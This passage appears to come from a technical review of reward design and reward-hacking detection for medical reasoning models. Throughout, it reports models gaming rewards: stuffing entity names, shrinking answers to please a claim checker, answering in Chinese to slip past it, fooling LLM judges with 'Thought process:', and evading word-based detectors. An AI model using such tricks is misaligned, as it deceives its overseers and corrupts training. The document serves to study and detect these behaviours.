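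When the untrained model couldn't work out an address from the script, it often copied the example addresses from its instructions, a habit this reward should discourage. These copies made up most of its false entries. Training reduced them, but less than giving the model tools for decoding text did. Training and tools together raised precision from 31% to 48%. However, the training included supervised fine-tuning as well as this reward, and no run left out the damping, so the damping's own effect is unknown.

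### Scoring probabilities

A different approach is to ask the model how likely each disease is and score the numbers. The Brier loss, a standard measure for forecasts, adds up the squared errors:

loss = sum over all candidates of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the correct disease and 0 for the others. A lower loss is better, so the reward would be the negative of the loss.

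With the same beliefs as in the list calculations (rhinitis 40%, pneumonia 35%, asthma 15%, enteritis 10%), the expected losses are as follows.

| Forecast | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The model's actual beliefs | 0.685 |
| 25% for each disease | 0.75 |
| 50% rhinitis, 50% pneumonia | 0.75 |
| 100% rhinitis | 1.2 |

The model's expected loss is 0.685 plus the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities it states and its actual estimates, so it does best by stating those estimates. Naming every disease doesn't help, because any probability given to one has to come from another. Naming a single disease with certainty has the highest expected loss of the forecasts in the table.

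The score also gives credit for near misses, which gating does not. If the patient has pneumonia, the honest forecast has a loss of 0.615 even though it put rhinitis first, while a forecast of 100% rhinitis has a loss of 2.

GRPO can undo this incentive for honesty, especially in small groups. Suppose a diagnosis is 90% likely and the only alternative is 10% likely. One response states 90% and another states 100%. The second has the lower loss nine times out of ten, but its loss is so much larger the tenth time that its average loss is higher (0.20 against 0.18). However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in a group of two turns every difference into advantages of the same size. The tenth case then counts no more than any of the other nine, so training pushes the model towards claiming certainty. Leaving out the division would restore the incentive.

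The score also works only with a fixed set of candidates. If a model can write its own list, a program has to decide whether "pneumonia, 20%" and "lung infection, 15%" are the same candidate, which brings back the problems of entity linking. The score ignores the reasoning trace. Dropping the structural reward entirely removes the reward for stuffing the trace, but also any direct incentive to reason along the path.

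### When a model learns to say too little

Any reward that penalizes extra entities depends on a complete reference. If the invented trace went on to recommend a chest X-ray to confirm pneumonia, its Jaccard index would fall from 1 to 0.75, because the X-ray isn't on the path. Considering rhinitis and rejecting it for a good reason would have the same effect. Stephen and Jha's model rules out the wrong options one by one, which they present as a sign of expert reasoning, but a precision penalty could lower its reward for doing so.

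Kim and colleagues partly address this problem. Their main reference lists came from reports on each script, which sometimes omit addresses that a reader could recover, so they had a stronger model propose additional ones. A match found in both the reports and the model's proposals gets full credit, one found only in the reports gets 0.85, and one found only in the proposals gets 0.40. A knowledge-graph reward could likewise give reduced credit for plausible entities that are not on the path, but this would also restore part of the incentive to add plausible names.

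If the reward gives precision too much weight, the safest response is a short one. Ryu and colleagues replaced FORK's formula with a simple average of precision and recall. Precision rose from 53.2% to 55.3%, but recall fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, not far above the untrained model's 22.6%. With an average, a model can make up for leaving things out by being more precise about the rest. FORK's formula makes this harder because either low precision or low recall sharply reduces the reward.

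Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, observed a more extreme case. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to search the medical literature and answer patients' questions. A checker splits each answer into claims and labels each one as supported by the retrieved evidence, contradicted by it, or neither. The reward is

total reward = answer score × (1 + checker score) + format penalty

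The answer score is agreement with a reference answer plus a small length term that stops rising at 80 characters. The checker score is an average over the claims. Depending on the checker's confidence in its label, a supported claim counts for up to 1 and a contradicted claim for as low as −1.5, while all other claims count for 0. At full confidence, an answer with nine supported claims and one contradicted claim has a checker score of 0.75, while an answer with a single supported claim scores 1. Multiplying by the answer score acts as a soft gate, but it doesn't remove this advantage of making fewer claims.

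With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes," which the checker judged fully supported.

Ji and colleagues then fixed one problem after another:

- They penalized answers under 50 characters and answers without the required tags. The average length recovered to 216 characters, but the model stopped searching the literature on 98% of questions.
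- They added a bonus of 0.1 for searching. The model searched on 96.6% of questions, but its answers shrank again, to 141 characters.
- In runs that also limited how many searches and checks each question could use, the model began to answer in Chinese, which the checker's English prompt could not handle. An instruction to respond in English stopped this.

The first of these problems is the reverse of entity stuffing. Similarly, a radiology model wrote shorter reports when Gundersen and colleagues rewarded it with RadGraph F1. The sequence also suggests that a developer who penalizes one trick should expect to look for the next.

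Ji and colleagues conclude that a checker should give only a moderately strong signal. A small classifier trained on medical text labelled 54% of claims as supported, compared with 86% for GPT-4o-mini, and the model trained with the classifier did not go through the same sequence. But a different base model reached 85% support with the same classifier and also avoided the sequence, so a high support rate doesn't always lead to it.

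The choice of checker also made little difference to the quality of the answers. The model scored 0.600 for similarity to physicians' answers when trained with the small classifier and 0.591 when trained with GPT-4o-mini, based on one training run each. A third checker labelled over 97% of claims as neither supported nor contradicted, so it contributed almost nothing to the reward. The model trained with it still scored 0.599, up from 0.538 before training. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from other parts of the training. Ji and colleagues suggest that the routine of searching, answering and checking taught the model to finish its answers in the required format.

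## Detecting that a model is naming entities instead of reasoning

A reward is a program, so developers can run it on any text before using it to train a model. If it gives a list of names as high a score as an argument, training will not favour the argument.

### Probing the reward before training

A probe is a response written to deserve a low score. The table gives five probes for the invented patient with pneumonia. Each keeps the correct final answer and changes only the trace, so any difference in reward comes from the trace. The rewards are the path term of Kansal and Jha, the Jaccard index, and the triple check from *Explore-on-Graph*, which tests whether each part of a triple appears anywhere in the trace.

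| Trace | Path term | Jaccard index | Triple check | A sound reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned answer: "One disease should explain the cough and the fever together. Pneumonia causes both." | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Full credit |
| Bare list: "Pneumonia, cough, fever." | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| The reasoned answer with its sentences swapped | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Somewhat less |
| Denial: "Pneumonia causes neither cough nor fever." | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
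| Question restated: "The patient has cough, fever and nasal congestion." | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 | Nothing |
| Every candidate: "Cough, fever and nasal congestion can come from pneumonia, rhinitis, asthma or enteritis." | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0 | Less than full credit |

All three rewards give the denial full credit. Stephen and Jha's gated reward does worst because all six traces name at least two path entities and so receive its maximum path term of 0.8.

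The right score for the swapped sentences is debatable. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, gave three models their own reasoning traces with the lines in random order and made them answer immediately. Accuracy barely changed on competition mathematics (from 91.3% to 90.9% for one model) but fell by 2 to 10 percentage points on programming problems. A shuffled trace can evidently hold the information that leads to the answer, so a sound reward might reduce its credit but shouldn't remove it.

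*CRoS* (2026) gives a trace a higher reward if shuffling it makes its answer less likely. To measure this, it runs a frozen copy of the model on the trace in its original order and in several random orders. A bare list of names should earn little, since the order of the names hardly matters.

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a reward for search agents more systematically. They made one kind of edit at a time to logged responses and counted a failure whenever the edited response received at least as much reward as the original.

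Deleting all the agent's searches lowered the reward on all 593 questions, as did citing a nonexistent passage. Even with no failures in 593 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5% (the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/593)). A third edit replaced a citation with a real passage the agent had never retrieved. This worked on 6.7% of questions when the researchers chose the best of up to eight substitutes.

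Strengthening one penalty reduced those failures to zero, but a larger set of penalties left them at 3.4%. Some original responses already incurred a penalty for citing passages outside the benchmark's official evidence, and the swap removed that penalty. Developers should therefore repeat every probe after changing any part of a reward, especially if the reward has several parts. The reward in *MedCEG* (2025), for example, combines entity coverage with scores for the structure and completeness of the reasoning.

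A probe can find a loophole that a model rarely uses. Liu and colleagues trained models on their reward with and without the stronger penalty, and only 18 of 58,368 training responses contained the kind of citation the penalty targets.

### Probes for language-model judges

A matching program gives no reward to a response that names no entities, but a language-model judge might. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model had learned to reply with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted these replies even though it had the correct answer to compare them with.

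The researchers then tested ten such responses on a range of judges, including Qwen2.5 72B, the judge from the collapsed run. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5 72B marked "Thought process:" alone as correct 67.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4. These are older models, so the rates may be lower now. The researchers also trained new judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong, and the new judges' rate of accepting such responses was close to zero on most of the tests.

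Other probes for judges look more like real answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses responses that discuss a question without answering it, fluent text on the wrong subject, and confident wrong answers. It also searches for new attacks, and found one that gives plausible reasoning followed by the wrong choice. The stuffed answer to the invented patient is similar. *MAWILE* (2026), a toolkit for testing judges, requires a statement of how each edit should change the verdict, which is a sensible rule for entity rewards too.

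Rewards for precision need to be tested with a trace that makes too few claims. *Lung-R1* (2026), a model for lung diseases, has a reward component equal to the share of a trace's medical claims that its graph supports, with half credit for partial support. A trace that claimed only "Pneumonia causes cough" would earn full marks on that component if the graph contained the fact.

### Warning signs during training

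Developers can easily log each response's length, the number of entities it names, and the precision and recall of those entities against the path. If recall rises while precision falls, the model is probably listing more names. If recall rises but precision holds steady, the model may be reasoning better or just copying more from the question. Separately counting the path entities that appear in neither the question nor the options would help distinguish these two cases.

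Length is a less reliable sign. E-GRPO's agent wrote longer thoughts to fool its matcher, but the model that learned to reply "Solution" wrote fewer than 30 tokens. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak judges may accept very long wrong answers. But *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found that length and drift from the original model each changed in much the same way whether or not the model was exploiting a loophole.

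The distribution of rewards can show more than the average. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports audits of training logs every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. In these audits, a large cluster of sessions with exactly the same score usually meant that the model was giving a constant answer. Under Kansal and Jha's reward, a cluster at exactly 0.5 would be suspicious, because a wrong answer gets that score when its trace names the whole path.

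Developers can also log a stricter score during training without using it as a reward. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find rules such as "trains with a red car go east". The reward checked only whether the model's output labelled the given trains correctly, so listing the eastbound trains one by one also passed. The researchers then checked the same output after renaming all the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule. The gap between the two scores opened midway through training and kept growing, while a second model trained on the stricter check showed almost no gap. For an entity reward, developers could train on coverage and log a triple match as the stricter score.

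#### When the reward rises and accuracy does not

Suppose the reward climbs for hundreds of steps while accuracy on held-out questions stays at 80%. Entity stuffing would produce this pattern, but so would better explanations of the same answers. The test may also be too small to show an improvement, since the margin of error with 500 questions is about 3.5 points.

A falling score on an outside benchmark is stronger evidence. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model with a reward model that predicts which replies psychologists prefer. The predicted preference kept rising, but the score on an outside counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to an average of 3.39 late in training. By then, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". A story-writing model trained the same way put the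 word "galactic" in almost every story. Neither reward used a graph, but in both cases a habit that is harmless in one response spread to most of them.

Accuracy can also improve while a model games its reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced a known flaw into a judge's score by adding a bonus of 0.5 for a feature such as particular words or self-praise. This let them track the quality score and the bonus separately. The model's score on HealthBench rose from 42.8 to 44.4 with a bonus for particular words and to 47.4 without any bonus, so a developer who saw only the first run might have considered it a success.

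The model exploited the flaw in six of eight runs. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the point where the bonus was clearly inflating rewards and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. They also used odds ratios to measure how strongly each feature was associated with good responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones.

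| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | A set format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

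Within each task, the model exploited a feature sooner if it already correlated with good responses. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is worrying for entity rewards. Correct attempts usually name more of the relevant entities, which is why developers chose to reward naming them, so a model may start overusing names early in training.

### Testing whether the names affect the answer

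After training, developers can change an entity and see whether the model's answer changes. This directly tests whether the answer depends on the names. Shuffling the options is a less direct test because it leaves the patient's description unchanged.

Studies of medical questions have found weak links between a model's stated reasoning and its answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer 100 exam questions and explain their reasoning. They then redacted one reasoning step at a time from the prompt and asked again. Redacting a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

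*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six models to name the clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one by one. Deleting a concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases, and in only 19.2% when the concept was a symptom. Deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21.2% against 39.8%). This may be because correct answers tend to come from easy questions, where the remaining clues are enough.

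Some of these changes may be random. In the researchers' worked example, deleting "DiGeorge syndrome" counts as changing the answer, although the abridged case they print doesn't mention the syndrome. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that deals with this by adding placebo edits, which change the wording but not the meaning. The test also scores all traces, including those with wrong answers, because leaving them out can bias the result.

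A low figure doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing a single step rarely had much effect, and attributes this to redundancy. If a trace mentions fever three times, deleting one mention may not change the answer even if the model relies on the fever.

The task also matters a great deal. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on five of six tasks, 74% to 88% of the steps OpenAI's o4-mini wrote were necessary for its answer, but on medical exam questions only 24% were. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary on the main tasks.

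#### Replacing an entity

Replacing an entity in a model's reasoning trace is a stricter test than deleting it, because if the model is using the entity, its answer should change to a particular new one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of invented facts to follow, such as "the *r* of X is Y". They replaced one entity in the trace, cut off everything after it, and let the model continue. Qwen3 4B's answer changed to the predicted one 88.2% of the time.

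The researchers then left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations at the same place with those from a run containing the other entity. This changed the answer as predicted only 76.9% of the time. Editing the text may therefore overstate how much the model originally relied on an entity, perhaps because the model rereads the altered text. The smaller Qwen3 1.7B scored 54.8% on the same test, with scores falling from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains.

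These rates are far higher than the medical ones, probably because the model can't know invented facts in advance and has to follow the chain. A medical model may recognize the disease from the question and write the explanation afterwards. None of these studies tested a model trained on a structural reward, so they give only a rough baseline for ordinary models.

For the invented patient, a tester could change "fever" to "nasal congestion" in the reasoned answer's first sentence, cut the trace there, and let the model continue. Rhinitis is the disease in the graph that explains both cough and nasal congestion, so a model that relies on its trace should switch to it. Changing "fever" to "raised temperature" would be the placebo. A careful model might notice that the trace omits the fever and go back to pneumonia, so one unchanged answer isn't a failure. A drop in the rate of predicted changes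 across hundreds of questions would be more informative.

### Automatic detectors

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) asked six language models to identify reward hacking in 5,021 transcripts. The category closest to entity stuffing is "output style gaming", which covers tricks such as keyword density, but its examples in this dataset are padded text. The table shows results for three of the models.

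| Detector | Correct overall | Correct on style gaming | Honest responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 94.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 95.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 66.2% | 35.3% |

Even a 2.2% false-positive rate is high when stuffing is rare. If 1% of responses were stuffed and the detector caught 90% of them, about seven in ten of its flags would be false. The flag rate would be more useful for comparing checkpoints, since a rise from 3% to 10% would suggest more stuffing even if many individual flags were wrong. The four strongest detectors tested on all the data were also 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on transcripts where the model used tools over several turns. That matters for search agents, though these transcripts differed from the others in several ways.

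A monitor that reads one response at a time can miss a gradual change. In the six runs with planted flaws where the model exploited the judge, Wang, Hao and colleagues found that monitors reading traces step by step missed the exploitation in three. An agent that could search the whole training log, compare early responses with late ones and run its own calculations detected it in all six. The agent's estimates of when exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Because all six runs involved exploitation, they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

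Wang, Joshi and colleagues detect shortcuts by cutting a trace at several points, forcing an answer at each, and measuring how early the model can earn its reward, since a model that has found a shortcut needs less of its trace. They flag a response as suspicious if it earns its reward earlier than the untrained model did on average. In one mathematics test, where the correct answer was hidden in the problem number, this method had an F1 score close to 1, while a language model reading the full traces scored about 0.7. On code, the method scored about 0.6 and the language model below 0.1.

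The method would need care with entity rewards because a strong model may know the diagnosis before it writes anything, which isn't cheating. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, and that cutting traces by up to 55% had a negligible effect on performance. Names that appear after the model has settled probably didn't influence the answer, so a reward for adding more of them probably just encourages padding.

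#### Penalties that change during training

Detection can also be used to adjust the reward during training. In Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, a large language model reads 32 recent responses and their rewards every five training steps and looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage. It can add one new penalty each time, provided the habit appears in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every response, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5 points. The system drops a penalty once no sampled response triggers it.

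The counselling model finished at 3.84 on the outside benchmark with these penalties and 3.39 without them. The story-writing model finished at 60.8 with them and 56.0 without. These gains reflect the whole method, so they don't show how often the smaller model wrongly penalizes a response. The method also can't act on a habit until the habit is visible in several responses.

Baldo and colleagues tried a more permanent repair by retraining their reward model on about 15,000 pairs that showed the habits they had found. The counselling model then exploited the retrained reward model in mostly different ways, and the benchmark score fell again.

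If a detector is part of the reward, the model can learn to evade it. *hacktrace* (2026) describes a coding model that learned to get around a penalty from a detector based on words. A detector based on the model's internal activations kept working during runs of 120 to 360 steps. Developers should therefore keep at least one detector out of the reward.

### Telling a shotgun list from a differential diagnosis

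A differential diagnosis and a list of scattered guesses can contain the same four diseases, so none of the entity counts can reliably tell them apart, and precision penalizes both. A language-model detector can check the reasons given for each disease, but a model can learn to write plausible reasons. Dynalize might detect that a model lists the same diseases for every patient, but it could also penalize a model that correctly gives a differential in every difficult case. Cutting the trace short doesn't help much, since a good doctor may name all the candidates before weighing them.

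It is more useful to check whether the list changes when the evidence does. If the invented patient had no fever, rhinitis would explain both remaining symptoms and pneumonia only one. A careful differential should then move pneumonia down or drop it, while a shotgun list would stay the same. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes MamaBench, a single-specialty benchmark that pairs cases in which one changed detail changes the correct diagnosis. The review also recommends extending step-removal tests from multiple-choice questions to free-text differentials.

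Changing the patient's details tests whether the model uses the evidence, but not whether it uses its written trace to do so. A model could revise its list correctly and still pad the trace with names, so the replacement test is also necessary.

### A proposed test protocol

The protocol below is a proposed test of Kansal and Jha's path reward. Nobody has validated its thresholds, most of which are set a little above the expected sampling error.

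Before training, a developer can take 600 questions, each with a correct reasoned trace that names the whole path, and make the five probes for each question. A probe other than the shuffled trace fails if it earns at least as much as the original. The reward passes only if no probe fails, which would put the true failure rate for each probe below 0.5%. The token version of this reward would fail on the bare list, the denial and the full list of candidates for every question. A developer should repair it or, if training goes ahead, treat the later tests as compulsory.

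**During training.** Train three models with the path term and three with the same answer term alone, all from the same starting model. After every 500 training questions, test each on the same 1,000 held-out questions and look for these signs in the models trained with the path term:

| Measurement | Warning threshold |
|---|---|
| Recall of path entities, beside accuracy | Recall is up 10 points from the start, but accuracy is less than 3 points above the answer-only models |
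| Precision of named entities | Down 10 points from the start |
| Entities per trace | Up by half from the start |
| Share of wrong answers whose trace names the whole path | Twice the starting share |

If two signs appear at two consecutive checkpoints, the team should pause the run. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote which trace should then read 100 traces from each group of models and mark the names that play no part in the argument.

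**After training.** Run two tests on both groups of models, whether or not any warning appeared.

1. *Replacement.* On 500 questions, replace one path entity in the trace with another that implies a different answer, and separately make a placebo edit. Include questions that the model got wrong. Subtract the rate at which the placebo changes the answer from the rate at which the replacement produces the predicted one. If the replacement works about 25% of the time and the placebo changes 5% of answers, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 6 points. The path-trained models fail if their average is at least 10 points lower than that of the answer-only models.
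2. *Paired patients.* Write 500 pairs of cases in which one finding changes the most likely diagnosis, and ask for a ranked list without giving options. Count how often the first diagnosis changes as it should. The path-trained models fail if their rate is at least 10 points lower, or if their lists are at least half as long again with no gain in how often they include the correct disease.

If the path-trained models name more entities and fail the replacement test, the developer should conclude that the reward encourages naming entities the models don't use, even if accuracy has improved. If they fail only the paired-patient test, they are more likely listing entities indiscriminately, and the first fix to try is a penalty for wrong candidates. If they pass both, the extra names probably contribute to the answers, and a warning during training isn't enough reason to drop the reward.
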